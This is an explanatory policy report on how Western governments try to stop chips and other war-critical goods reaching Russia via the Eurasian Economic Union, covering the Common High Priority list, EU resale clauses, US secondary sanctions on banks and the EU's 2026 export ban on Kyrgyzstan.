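# Western pressure on the re-export of chips to Russia through the Eurasian Economic Union

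## The customs union route and the shared list of restricted goods

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan have led a coalition that restricts exports to Russia of semiconductors, machine tools and other goods its arms industry needs. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, also includes Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan in the coalition. Direct sales of the most war-critical goods from these countries to Russia have almost ended. Western components still turn up in Russian weapons, partly because of re-export, which is the sale of imported goods to another country.

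One route for re-exporting restricted goods to Russia runs through the Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU), the customs union of Russia, Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. China is a larger channel, accounting for about three quarters of reported exports of these goods to Russia, but Western governments have some leverage over the EAEU route because part of the trade begins with a sale by a Western company. They have tried to close the route by listing the goods that matter most, placing legal obligations on exporters and banks, and pressing the governments of the transit countries.

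### Inside the customs union

The union's five members form a single customs territory. Goods from outside clear customs once, at whichever member's border they enter. The importer declares them there and pays duty at a common rate, and the members divide the revenue among their budgets. Under Articles 25 and 28 of the *Treaty on Eurasian Economic Union* (2014), the goods can then move between members without customs declarations or duties and, with some exceptions, without transport or sanitary checks. The purpose is to make trade between neighbours cheap, and the EU's internal market works in much the same way for the same reason.

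A German distributor might sell a batch of ordinary commercial processors to a trading company in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan. The distributor declares the export to German customs, with Kyrgyzstan as the destination. It has no reason to think the chips are going any further, and the sale is lawful (even the EU's April 2026 export ban on Kyrgyzstan covers only selected goods). The trading company declares the processors on arrival and pays any duty it owes. It then sells them to a buyer in Russia and sends them north by lorry through Kazakhstan. Nobody has to file a customs declaration for this second journey, so the resale may leave no customs record, only an invoice, a freight document and a bank transfer.

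That makes the trade easy, but also hard to see from outside. German statistics correctly record an export to Kyrgyzstan, and Kyrgyz statistics correctly record an import from Germany, but the Russian entry is missing. Russia has stopped publishing its aggregated customs data, so analysts have to rely on its trading partners' reports. Kazakhstan's reports of listed goods in the UN's trade database stop at February 2024, as Risinger and colleagues note.

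The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from Western exports. Risinger and colleagues looked at how much of each coalition country's trade in war-critical goods went to Russia before the invasion, and how much went to the other EAEU members afterwards. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Finland and Sweden had depended most on the Russian market. Countries that depended heavily on it were generally the slowest to leave and the most likely to redirect their exports to Russia's customs union partners. The study treats this pattern only as suspicious, because the redirected flows are not always large enough to be clearly destined for Russia. Some of the growth could also be innocent, since a Kazakh factory that used to buy German parts through a dealer in Moscow may now have to order them directly.

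The union's members also want better tracking inside the union. *Eurasian Economic Commission* (Davydov and Mozer, 2026), a review of the union's customs work, lists among its goals the electronic tracking of goods and wider use of navigation seals, which are locks that transmit a cargo's position. But the aim is faster trade, and the data would go to the members' own authorities. A complete record of the Bishkek lorry's journey would be of little use to German authorities if only the Kyrgyz, Kazakh and Russian authorities could read it.

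Article 29 of the treaty still leaves each member free to restrict trade with the others on certain grounds, including national security and the fulfilment of international obligations. During 2026, Russia itself stopped or limited imports of Armenian mineral water, flowers, tomatoes and stone fruit, according to PAN.am's *EAEU members consider temporarily suspending treaty for Armenia* (2026). A transit government would therefore have some legal room to hold back processors, but whether it wants to is a political matter, with Russia as its neighbour and trading partner.

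The American restrictions cover Belarus as well as Russia, because Belarus supported the invasion, so Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are the only members where a Western exporter can ordinarily sell. But on 29 May 2026 the other four members threatened to suspend Armenia over its push to join the EU, according to RFE/RL's *Russian-Led Bloc Threatens To Suspend Armenia Due To Its EU Ambitions*. By October the four were studying a joint suspension that would last until Armenians had voted on which union they want, and their leaders were due to meet in December. Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, has said that such a referendum could take place in autumn 2027, according to UNN's *Між Брюсселем та москвою* (2026). A suspension would presumably bring back customs formalities between Armenia and the other four, and re-exporters in Yerevan would then lose the advantage that those in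 Bishkek have.

### The Common High Priority list

If nobody can monitor the inner borders, the next best option is to monitor the relevant goods before they enter the union. To do that, the coalition needed a common way to identify them, and it chose the customs code, also called the HS code after the World Customs Organization's Harmonized System. Every traded good has one, and the first six digits are the same worldwide, so the processors in the German distributor's shipment fall under 8542.31 in both Hamburg and Bishkek. The EAEU bases its goods classification on the same system.

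The Common High Priority list contains 50 such codes. The European Commission drew it up with the authorities of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Much of the evidence came from taking apart equipment captured or wrecked on the battlefield. The Commission's text, which the compliance firm Respectus reproduces in its *List of Common High Priority Items* (2024), mentions the Kalibr and Kh-101 cruise missiles, the Orlan-10 drone and the Ka-52 helicopter. Other codes are on the list because Russia needs the goods to develop or manufacture such weapons. Many of the goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses.

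The list began in May 2023, when the US government issued guidance on nine codes that now make up tiers 1 and 2. A month later the EU was circulating a version titled "List of High Priority Battlefield Items", and Malta's sanctions board linked to it in *Addressing the circumvention of EU export restrictions against Russia* (SMB, 2023). By July the American version had 38 codes. In September the partners met in Washington and added seven more, including bearings for heavy vehicles and antennas for navigation systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, announced the additions in *Commerce, International Partners Continue Coordination in Response to Russia’s Illegal Invasion* (2023). The last five codes, for computer-controlled machine tools and their parts, were added in February 2024 and brought the total to 50.

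The partners say they will keep adjusting the list, but in December 2026 the official page for the European Commission's *List of common high priority items* (2024) still gave 22 February 2024 as the date of the last update. A fixed list lets analysts follow the same goods from year to year, but it is a less reliable guide to what Russian weapons makers are buying now.

The codes fall into four tiers, two of them split, in rough order of how much they matter to Russian weapons:

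| Tier | Codes | What it holds | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits | Processors, memory chips, amplifiers |
| 2 | 5 | Communications, navigation and passive electronics | Routers, radio navigation equipment, capacitors |
| 3.A | 16 | Other electronic components, available from more suppliers | Transistors, diodes, connectors, antennas, digital cameras |
| 3.B | 9 | Mechanical and other components | Bearings, aircraft and drone parts, telescopic sights |
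| 4.A | 11 | Mainly equipment for making and testing electronics | Chip-making machines, oscilloscopes, signal generators |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and parts | Lathes, milling machines, machining centres |

Tier 1 consists of 8542.31 (processors and controllers), 8542.32 (memories), 8542.33 (amplifiers) and 8542.39 (other integrated circuits). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) puts them first because precision-guided weapons depend on them, Russia does not make them, and only a limited number of manufacturers do. The last two reasons concern how much leverage sellers have over Russia. Missiles need bearings too, but many countries sell bearings, so one seller's refusal hurts Russia less. Advanced chips come from fewer places, and several of the main producing countries, including Taiwan and South Korea, belong to the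 coalition. Tier 2 ranks lower because Russia may be able to make some of those goods, although it prefers to buy them from the United States and its partners.

Servers and computer cards are on the list, but not near the top. Code 8471.50, for the processing units of computers, covers many servers and is in tier 3.A. Code 8471.80 covers computer units other than processing, storage, input or output units, which can include add-in cards. It is in tier 4.A, with the test equipment. The list has a gap because 8471.50 excludes anything that belongs under 8471.41 or 8471.49, the codes for certain complete computers and systems, and neither of those is listed.

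The list covers AI computing hardware. Bare AI chips fall under 8542.31, and AI servers and cards can fall under the two 8471 codes. The American text also names 3A090, the US control number for advanced AI chips, among the classifications its codes include. But the partners built the list around the ordinary microelectronics found in missiles and drones, and no code on it separates an AI accelerator from an office server or a cheap controller.

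### Where the bans are

Each member's own law, not the list, sets the prohibitions: Regulation 833/2014 in the EU, the Export Administration Regulations in the United States, and the Russia Regulations in the United Kingdom. Those laws cover far more than the 50 codes on the list, and *Russia Sanctions*, the UK government page that carries the British version, warns that the list does not cover all the sanctions. An exporter can break the law with a product that is not on the list, and can also lawfully sell a listed product to Kyrgyzstan, as the German distributor did.

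National law also determines who has committed an offence when the processors reach Russia. EU export restrictions bind European entities, according to the Council of the EU's *Sanctions against Russia explained*, and the Bishkek trading company is not one. American law also covers some goods made outside the United States with American technology, and its most comprehensive controls apply to tiers 1 and 2. If the processors fall within those rules, the trading company may break US law by sending them on, although it has never operated in the United States and may have broken no Kyrgyz law. The US government can then blacklist the company, which is often the only penalty available.

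The Commission offers the list to exporters as a guide for checking their customers, and to the customs services of partner countries that do not want their territory used for evasion. The American version is also meant for banks, transport companies and freight forwarders. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked companies to take extra care when shipping listed goods abroad, especially the tier 1 chips, so that customers would not pass them on to Russian missile and drone programmes. Companies had reason to comply with this request because they might be held liable if they ignored the warning and the chips turned up in Russia.

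### What a customs code can and cannot show

The argument for a short list of codes is mostly practical. The Harmonized System has more than five thousand six-digit codes, and no customs service can treat them all as urgent. A freight forwarder can load 50 codes into its software, and a Kyrgyz customs officer can search for them without any training in electronics. The technical classifications that export control lawyers use are more precise but much harder to apply. According to the American bureau, the 50 codes span 27 control numbers, as well as low-technology goods that have no specific control number. Choosing the right control number for a chip requires knowing its performance, which a bank clerk looking at an invoice usually does not know, whereas the customs code is already on the form.

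Because countries report trade under the same six-digit customs codes, an analyst can add up German exports to Kyrgyzstan under 8542.31, compare them with the years before 2022, and judge whether a small economy plausibly needs that many processors. Risinger and colleagues built their tracker this way. The method works better for small countries than for big trading hubs. They say the legitimate trade in listed goods in Hong Kong, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates is so large that separating out re-exports to Russia is unrealistic.

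The weakness comes from the same simplicity. Customs officials designed the codes for collecting duties and compiling statistics, so a single code can cover goods with very different military uses. Code 8542.31 covers both the controller in a washing machine and a processor that could steer a missile. Code 8517.62 includes ordinary network routers, and 8548.00 covers electrical parts of machinery not classified elsewhere in their chapter. The EU's text describes 8536.69 as plugs and sockets for up to 1,000 volts, while the American text describes it as coaxial, multi-contact and ribbon-cable connectors, so an exporter could associate the same code with household hardware or with avionics, depending on which text they read.

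Each listed code covers a broad range of goods, so a bank that refuses every payment for one will block a good deal of harmless trade with Central Asia, and a customs officer who stops every such shipment will mostly find household electronics. A jump in trade under a code does not show which goods were shipped, and the total can stay steady while buyers switch from cheap controllers to the few types of chip that a missile factory wants. A dishonest shipper can also declare the goods under a neighbouring code that nobody is watching.

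A German distributor can conclude from the code on an order form only that the order deserves some questions. These include whether a buyer in Bishkek makes anything that needs processors, whether it existed before 2022, and who its customers are. Customs tables don't contain the answers, and the seller and the banks that handle the payment are best placed to ask.

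## Binding exporters and banks: the contract clause and secondary sanctions

In one week of December 2023, the EU and the United States both tried to make private companies check whether their business was supplying Russia. The EU's 12th sanctions package required exporters to include a ban on resale to Russia in their contracts, and an American executive order threatened sanctions on foreign banks that serve Russia's arms industry. The contract clause has little effect unless the seller finds out where the goods went, but a bank that fears sanctions can refuse a payment because it looks suspicious.

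### What the clause requires

Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014 requires exporters to include a no re-export clause in their contracts, forbidding the buyer to re-export the goods to Russia or for use there. The European Commission's *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024), a set of answers to exporters' questions, explains that the duty covers everything on the Common High Priority list, plus certain aviation goods, jet fuel and firearms. Many other goods that the EU bars from Russia need no clause. Clifford Chance's *Guidance published on no re-export to Russia clauses* (2024) says that non-EU companies must also include the clause when they export from the EU.

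Contracts with buyers in eleven partner countries, including the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea, are exempt from the clause. Contracts with buyers anywhere else outside the EU need it, including those in Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Hong Kong and Türkiye. As of mid-2024, the requirement also covered buyers in Taiwan and Singapore, even though both restrict exports to Russia themselves.

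The rule required contracts concluded from 19 December 2023 onwards to contain the clause by 20 March 2024, but older contracts could run without it until 19 December 2024. A distributor with a long-standing supply agreement could therefore keep supplying Bishkek on the old terms for another year.

Each clause must provide "adequate remedies" for a breach, and the European Commission says these should be strong enough to deter the buyer. Its examples are ending the contract and charging a penalty. It also offers a model text, which exporters can adopt or replace with their own. Under the model, the buyer promises not to sell the goods to Russia directly or indirectly, to make its best efforts to stop later buyers from doing so, and to set up a system to monitor them. The buyer must provide information about its compliance within two weeks of the seller's request. The model sets the penalty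 as a percentage of the price of the goods or of the whole agreement, whichever is higher, but leaves the percentage blank.

A seller that becomes aware of a breach must inform its national authority at once. It must also be able to prove, if the authority asks, that its contracts comply. If a buyer refuses the clause, the Commission advises the seller not to sell.

The 14th package, in June 2024, exempted contracts with foreign public authorities and international organisations from the rule, although exporters must report any they sign. Since 26 December 2024, the package has also required companies that sell listed goods to non-partner countries to assess and document the risk that the goods will end up in Russia, and to have procedures for managing that risk. It also requires European parent companies to make their "best efforts" to keep foreign subsidiaries from undermining the sanctions.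 How much they must do depends largely on how far they control the subsidiary, as Mondaq's *Extraterritorial application of EU sanctions targeting Russia* explains. The duty on parent companies matters for chips because a subsidiary can sell them from a warehouse in Asia without the chips passing through German customs.

The 20th package, in April 2026, addressed some of sellers' legal worries. Until then, a buyer in a transit country could sue a European company that had stopped deliveries on suspicion of re-export. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) extended the EU's ban on satisfying such claims to those from buyers in non-partner countries who sell banned goods. It also clarified that the duty to report information to the authorities covers suspicious transactions and attempted circumvention. It introduced a similar resale clause for oil tankers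 and explicitly protected sellers from liability for a buyer's breach if they had done the proper checks and acted in good faith. Chip exporters have no such specific protection and must rely on the regulation's general defence, which covers people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking the rules.

### What the distributor can find out

Suppose the German distributor sells €100,000 of processors to the Bishkek trading company under a contract that includes the Commission's model clause and a 30% penalty. The trading company sells them to a second Kyrgyz company, which has made no promises to the distributor and sends them to Russia. The trading company may be in breach because it promised to monitor its customers, but the distributor has to find that out first.

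It is hard for a distributor in Germany to prove the resale, because everyone who holds the few records of it has a reason to hide them. The distributor can demand an explanation within two weeks, but only from the company it suspects. If it finds proof, perhaps because a Ukrainian investigator reads a serial number off a drone, it still has to win a case and collect €30,000 from a company that may have no assets by then.

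The penalty is also a weak financial deterrent. If the trading company charges its customer 50% more than it paid, it makes €50,000 on a €100,000 order. If it has a one in ten chance of having to pay a €30,000 penalty, the expected cost is €3,000. These figures are invented, but with any plausible ones, a penalty that the seller can rarely enforce has to be many times larger than the profit to deter re-export. Losing a reliable European supplier probably matters more to a company that hopes to stay in business, but not to one set up to handle a few shipments. The distributor also has a reason not to look too closely, because it would lose a paying customer.

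The clause is still useful with honest buyers, who now have a reason to question their own customers. A buyer's refusal to sign is also a warning that takes little effort to get, and a signed promise makes it easier to stop deliveries. But these benefits mostly come before the sale.

American advice from 2023 focused on that earlier stage. The Bureau of Industry and Security recommended that exporters of goods under the nine codes in tiers 1 and 2 ask customers outside the coalition for a signed certificate. According to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub, the customer states in it whether it will use the goods, build them into something else, keep them in stock or resell them, and names the end user if known. The customer also confirms that sending the goods to Russia or Belarus requires a licence, and undertakes to follow American export rules, check later buyers against US blacklists and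 pass the same obligations on to them.

Exporters didn't have to ask for this American certificate, and it covered far fewer goods than the European clause. But the customer has to state facts that the distributor can check before shipping. If the trading company writes that it assembles heating controllers, it should have a workshop. The certificate also rests on export law that, for some goods, still applies after resale, so the customer's promise has force even if the exporter doesn't sue. It is no better than the clause at stopping a customer who is willing to lie.

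### What a bank stands to lose

The Bishkek company also needs a bank to collect money from its Russian customer and pay the German distributor. President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, aimed at such banks, on 22 December 2023. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, said Russia had been moving trade and payments through third countries to evade sanctions, according to Thompson Hine's *President Biden Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Foreign Financial Institutions* (2024).

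A foreign bank risks sanctions under the order if it carries out a significant transaction for certain people and companies under US sanctions, or if it handles a significant transaction or provides a service involving Russia's "military-industrial base". The US Treasury can act whether the bank did this "knowingly or unknowingly", according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024). In June 2024 the Treasury widened the military-industrial base to include everyone sanctioned under Executive Order 14024, the main American order on Russia (Fernandez and Caballero, *OFAC Expands Secondary Sanctions Targeting FFIs Transacting with Sanctioned Russian Persons*, 2024). That group includes Russia's largest banks. A Kyrgyz bank can therefore face sanctions because of where a payment comes from, even if it does not know that the payment is for processors.

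OFAC, the Treasury office that runs US sanctions, can respond by freezing the bank's property in the United States, or by closing or restricting its correspondent accounts, which are the accounts it holds with US banks. Small foreign banks need such an account, directly or through an intermediary, to move dollars for their customers. Without one, the Bishkek bank can't easily pay for any customer's imports in dollars, even if that customer has never traded with Russia.

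Banks tend to react to the threat of secondary sanctions faster than traders do. A bank might earn a few hundred dollars on a payment for processors, but handling it would put the bank's whole dollar business at risk. A blacklisted trading company can close and reopen under a new name, which a bank can't easily do because it has a licence, depositors and years of relationships with other banks. A bank can also act on suspicion. A distributor has to show that the chips reached Russia before it can claim a penalty, while a bank can refuse a payment because the customer is a company founded six months ago that has suddenly started buying electronics. As a result, banks will also turn away some honest customers.

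The coalition partners warned in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Russia Export Controls Communique* (2024) that anyone providing banking services for unauthorised shipments of listed goods to Russia risked sanctions from the United States and its allies.

In the spring of 2024, after the United States had sanctioned the operator of Russia's Mir payment cards, nearly all Armenian banks stopped accepting the cards, and Kyrgyzstan's card-processing centre cut them off too. But those cards mostly served tourists and migrant workers, and a bank loses more business when it refuses corporate customers. Risinger and colleagues say that American warnings to Central Asian states also led to changes in behaviour on trade payments, but they give no figures for the region. This evidence does not show that Kazakh, Kyrgyz and Armenian banks have generally stopped processing payments for re-exports.

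### Kyrgyz banks and crypto platforms on the lists

Western governments have mostly carried out the threat in Kyrgyzstan. The table's 2025 data come from 24.kg's *EU sanctions against Kyrgyzstan*, and its 2026 data come from Ismailov's *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package* (2026).

| Date | Who imposed sanctions | Bank or platform |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK, after the US | Keremet Bank |
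| August 2025 | UK | Capital Bank of Central Asia; the crypto exchanges Grinex (already under US sanctions) and Meer |
| October 2025 | EU | Tolubai Bank and Eurasian Savings Bank |
| November 2025 | Canada | Capital Bank of Central Asia; the A7 payment platform |
| July 2026 | EU | EcoIslamicBank; crypto platforms in Kyrgyzstan and five other countries |

The EU's 21st sanctions package penalised EcoIslamicBank for connecting to SPFS, Russia's alternative to the SWIFT messaging system. Since 13 August, a transaction ban has forbidden anyone under EU jurisdiction to do business with the bank. The Bishkek company could no longer pay the German distributor through it, but could open an account at another Kyrgyz bank. According to The Messenger's *EU Sanctions 14 Crypto Platforms, Georgian Oil Refinery* (2026), the same package imposed transaction bans on three other non-Russian banks that the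 EU accused of helping Russia evade sanctions, and listed four entities linked to A7.

Banks can get off the EU's list, which gives them a reason to change. In April 2026 the EU lifted its transaction bans on five foreign financial entities because they had "taken measures to close loopholes" and ended the activities the EU objected to. This is decent evidence that listing a bank can change its conduct. But the Council of the European Union doesn't name the five in its explanation or say that any was Kyrgyz, and it added four new entities at the same time. The Kyrgyz government maintains that the sanctions on its banks are unjustified.

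Payments can also bypass banks altogether, which is the bigger problem. After the EU sanctioned the Russian crypto exchange Garantex in February 2025, its business moved to other companies. The EU concluded that new platforms would keep replacing those it listed, so its April 2026 sanctions package banned dealings with every crypto provider established in Russia. The ban does not cover providers registered in Kyrgyzstan, so the EU had to list some of them separately in July.

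The April package also targeted brokers who settle trade without any cross-border payment. Suppose a Russian factory owes the Bishkek company for processors, while a Kyrgyz fuel importer owes a Russian refinery a similar amount. A broker can have the fuel importer pay the Bishkek company and the factory pay the refinery. This settles both debts without moving money between the countries, so no American or European bank has a transaction to review. EU companies may not deal with brokers that the EU identifies as offering this service, but the ban doesn't apply to the Bishkek company or the fuel importer because they aren't EU companies.

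On 23 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a 22nd package, which Powers (2026), in *EU proposes package of Russian sports sanctions, visa bans*, describes as including a crypto "blockade" of Kyrgyzstan. All 27 member states have to agree, and the measures may well change in the process, according to Cook (2026), in *EU proposes sweeping new Russia sanctions targeting banks, crypto and sports events*. In early December it was still a proposal. (Some Russian coverage uses the name "22nd package" for a different measure, the EU's listing of almost 1,600 people and companies in October.)

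### Two tests of the threat

India offers the best evidence that pressure on banks can work quickly. In an average month of 2023, Russia imported between about $1 million and $10 million of tier 3.A electronics from India. Risinger and colleagues found that these imports reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, when only China supplied more. In July, US Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo had reportedly sent the Indian Banks' Association a thinly veiled threat. In September, imports fell by about 95% from the previous month, to $7 million.

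The trade still peaked after the letter, perhaps because companies were completing orders they had already paid for. Russia and India were also trying to balance their trade, and the KSE researchers attribute some of the fall to this, though less than to the American threat. Russia may not have lost the full $130 million of electronics a month, since buyers could have turned to other countries. Thailand's exports of listed goods to Russia, for example, reached a record $32 million in February 2025, the last month for which it reported data.

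The Indian boom began after the executive order. Banks had known since December 2023 that they could face sanctions for this kind of business, but the trade grew enormously over the following eight months. It collapsed only after an American official reportedly addressed the Indian banks directly.

Prices of Chinese goods support the same conclusion. If the order had frightened the banks that handle trade between China and Russia, sellers should have found it harder to get paid and so charged Russian customers more. In a later edition of their tracker, Risinger and colleagues measured how much more Russia pays China for listed goods than China's other customers do. This premium didn't rise immediately after the order, and a comparison with the world price gave the same result. The premium reached about 300% in 2025, meaning Russia paid about four times as much as other buyers, but it had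 already doubled in 2023, when China began selling Russia much more.

This test is weaker than it looks because companies may have agreed their prices months in advance, and a bank's refusal might delay or cancel a shipment rather than raise its price. The study contains no causal claims. Sellers in China also have far more bargaining power over Russia than a trading company in Bishkek does, so the result can't be assumed to hold for the EAEU. Still, neither test suggests that the order did much on its own. Banks probably paid more attention when they thought Washington was looking at them in particular.

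### American enforcement since 2025

If that is right, continued US scrutiny matters a good deal, and it did continue through 2025, at least intermittently. Washington sanctioned Keremet and Grinex, and when it sanctioned the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil that autumn, OFAC repeated its warning to foreign banks about Russia's military-industrial base, according to AMLP Forum's *OFAC sanctions Russia's 2 largest oil companies*.

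American policy softened in 2026. In September Congress passed the Lindsey Graham Act, which would have imposed a range of new sanctions on Russia from 18 October, but President Trump used a waiver clause in the act to suspend them. Grozoubinski (2026) reviewed the act section by section in *The Russian Sanctions Trump just Cancelled* and concluded that the president had waived every part that would have had any effect. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the decision "regrettable" (The Brussels Times, *EU condemns US waiver of Russia sanctions, warns of weakened global pressure*, 2026). The same month, the US Treasury licensed sales of Russian diesel until 7 April 2027 (Kommersant, *Евросоюз в пику Дональду Трампу одобрил новый 22-й пакет антироссийских санкций*, 2026), and the administration extended a sanctions waiver for Lukoil into 2027 (Euronews, *US extends sanctions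 waiver for Russian oil giant Lukoil*, 2026).

These concessions do not legalise chip payments. The waiver applied to the new act, not to Executive Order 14114, and the other concessions were about oil. But 24.kg's list, which runs to April 2026, shows no US action against a Kyrgyz bank after Keremet, and the later additions came from the UK, the EU and Canada. They can cut a bank off from their own currencies, but only the United States can cut it off from US dollars. Kyrgyz banks have less reason to expect that than they did in 2024.

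## Pressing transit governments: envoy visits and the export ban on Kyrgyzstan

Contract clauses and bank sanctions bypass the government of the transit country, which has powers that exporters and banks lack. Kyrgyz customs officers see the processors arrive from Germany, and the Kyrgyz state can question the importer or shut down the trading company. The EU repeatedly asked Kyrgyzstan to stop the re-exports. In April 2026, it concluded that its requests had failed and banned exports of two types of goods to the whole country, its first such ban on a transit state.

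### What the EU's envoy asked for

David O'Sullivan, the EU's International Special Envoy for the Implementation of EU Sanctions, made many of the requests to transit governments. The European Commission monitors exports of listed goods, and O'Sullivan talks to the governments of countries where the trade looks suspicious. He can't give them orders, so his influence depends on what they think the EU will do if they refuse.

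O'Sullivan visited Bishkek in late February 2026 and raised the country's banks, its crypto business and some of its imports. He said the EU was closely watching about 80 dual-use goods shipped from Europe to Kyrgyzstan (Interfax, *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time*, 2026). Citing local coverage, Bland reports that about 50 of these had turned up in Russian weapons and the other 30 or so were industrial goods used to make such weapons (*EU Sanctions Seminar in Bishkek Puts Kyrgyzstan’s Russia Trade Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The group of 50 is presumably the Common High Priority list. O'Sullivan also claimed that traders were bringing metalworking machines and radio equipment into Kyrgyzstan only to send them on to Russia (Goedemans, *EU targets Kyrgyzstan as Brussels seeks to prevent Russian sanctions evasion*, 2026).

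His request was narrow. According to *EU imposes “anti-circumvention” sanctions on Kyrgyzstan for assisting Russia* (Thompson, 2026), he said that the EU respected Kyrgyzstan's close relations with Russia and did not want to interfere with legitimate trade, and that giving up the transit of a few goods would not affect the economy. He may well be right about the economy as a whole, but the traders who profit from re-exports would notice, and so would Moscow. The Kyrgyz president, Sadyr Japarov, was in the Kremlin on 24 April, the day the ban took effect, and a few days later he publicly thanked Vladimir Putin for five years of support.

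The visit also came late. RFE/RL had seen a draft of the ban earlier in February and described it in *Kyrgyzstan May Be First State Targeted Under EU Anti‑Circumvention Rules*. The Kyrgyz government therefore knew quite precisely what the EU was threatening when O'Sullivan arrived. It may also have concluded that the EU had already decided, in which case Kyrgyzstan had less to gain from new controls.

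Other European governments were also raising the subject. Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, was due to discuss sanctions evasion and energy in Berlin that month with his counterparts from all five Central Asian countries.

### What Kyrgyzstan has done

Daniyar Amangeldiev, the first deputy head of the Kyrgyz cabinet, told RFE/RL in February that the government was consulting O'Sullivan and had restricted exports of weapons and "sensitive goods". Japarov has proposed an independent audit of the country's banks. He has also made the economy minister, Bakyt Sydykov, his special representative on sanctions policy, according to Radio Azattyk's *У президента Кыргызстана появился спецпредставитель по санкционной политике*.

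The most concrete step is an order for 50 companies to stop operating because state agencies thought they carried a high sanctions risk. Ismailov points out that the government did not publish their names, owners or lines of business. Outsiders therefore can't check whether these companies ever handled listed goods, or whether their owners have since opened new companies.

Even a government that wanted to stop the trade would struggle to enforce an export ban inside the customs union, because goods leave for Russia without a customs declaration. Kyrgyz officials have a better chance of stopping the goods when they arrive from Germany, because an officer can ask the importer who will use them. Officials could also inspect the trader's books afterwards. Both checks would mean treating some imports with suspicion even though they are legal and the importer has paid the duty.

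### Listing companies one at a time

When a government does not stop a re-exporter, the coalition can blacklist the company. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have sanctioned companies or banks in Central Asia and the Caucasus. In July 2026 the EU placed three companies registered in Bishkek (Nova Proekt, Rama Group and Shisan) under tighter export controls. EU companies may now sell them sensitive goods only in narrowly defined circumstances, and face restrictions on providing related technical or financial services. The listing does not automatically freeze their assets.

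The coalition's members don't always list the same company at the same time. The EU's July list also included two Kazakh companies, KBR-Technologies and TauKZ. Ismailov notes that the United States had sanctioned KBR-Technologies in June 2024, 25 months before the EU, and the United Kingdom had sanctioned TauKZ that November, 20 months before the EU. In the meantime, a careless German seller could have checked only the EU's list and missed both companies.

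A listing works best against a business that can't easily move, such as a chemical plant with buildings, equipment and a workforce. In April the EU listed one, the Fergana Chemical Plant in Uzbekistan, which it accused of supplying cellulose to Russian gunpowder factories, according to Fergana's *Kyrgyzstan accused the EU of double standards* (2026). The Bishkek trading company may have little more than an office, a bank account and a customer in Russia. If the EU lists it, the owner can register another company, perhaps in a relative's name, and place the next order with the same German distributor. The distributor's software won't find the new name on the blacklist.

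The EU tries to make this harder by recording registration numbers, aliases and addresses. Its April list contains two Moscow companies, Mossklad and Stanki Optom ("machine tools wholesale"), with the same street address. An exporter who searches by address might spot a successor that moves into the same building. But the EU needs evidence about each company and the agreement of 27 governments to list it, while the owner can replace it with some paperwork and a bank willing to open an account. The EU has already recognised this problem with crypto platforms in Russia, which it now bans as a group.

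### A ban on a whole country

The EU's anti-circumvention tool avoids the problem of replacement companies by targeting the destination country instead of the buyer. The EU created it in June 2023 as part of its 11th sanctions package. With this tool, the EU can ban exports of selected goods to a third country if it already bars those goods from Russia and they are reaching Russia through that country. Goedemans recalls that the EU at the time called this a "last resort measure" for cases where other attempts had failed.

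The Council of the European Union had to justify the Kyrgyz ban on two grounds, the goods and the country. It found a "continuing and particularly high risk" that Kyrgyz companies would pass the goods on to Russia. On the second ground, it found that the risk was "systematic and persistent" and that the Kyrgyz authorities were failing to prevent re-export. The Council cited O'Sullivan's efforts and technical talks between officials, and concluded that Kyrgyzstan had neither adopted nor enforced sufficient measures despite "multiple requests".

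Under this test, the EU has to show a risk of re-export to Russia and a failure by the Kyrgyz authorities to prevent it. It doesn't have to trace a particular machine to a Russian factory or prove that the Kyrgyz government intended to help Russia. That makes the tool much easier to use than a penalty clause, where the seller has to prove the resale. But it also leaves a lot to judgement, because there is no fixed number of inspections or permitted level of trade that would have been enough.

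Even so, the EU did not use the tool for almost three years, probably in large part because of its design. The EU can use it only as a last resort, once diplomacy has visibly failed, and a government can postpone that moment by continuing to talk. All 27 member states also have to agree, including those whose companies sell the goods. Diplomats told RFE/RL in February that Germany might oppose the ban to protect its machinery and electronics exporters. A German government spokesperson declined to say how Germany would vote, but mentioned Central Asia's importance for energy and raw materials.

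In the end, Hungary and Slovakia held up the ban, not Germany. Their vetoes had stalled the 20th sanctions package since February, according to Fergana's *EU Hits Kyrgyzstan With First-Ever Anti-Circumvention Sanctions in 20th Russia Package* (2026). Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary lost an election in mid-April, and the Council adopted the package on 23 April. Most of the package had nothing to do with Kyrgyzstan, so the vetoes are weak evidence of how much support the Kyrgyz ban had. They do show that an unrelated dispute can delay a measure against a transit country for months.

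### The two banned codes

The ban took the form of two legal acts. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/508* (2026) set the policy, and Regulation 2026/506 made it binding on companies. They cover two customs codes:

- 8457 10, machining centres for working metal. Arms factories use these to make high-precision components.
- 8517 62, machines that receive, convert and transmit voice, images or other data, including switches and routers. Armies use them for field communications and for exchanging data with drones.

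In its official announcement, the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, wrote that the ban covered "any computer numerical control machine and radios", but exporters have to go by the codes, which cover a rather different set of goods. The Common High Priority list has five codes for computer-controlled machine tools and their parts, and the ban covers only the one for machining centres. It leaves out lathes and milling machines, which have their own codes. But the network code includes a lot of office equipment that few people would call a radio.

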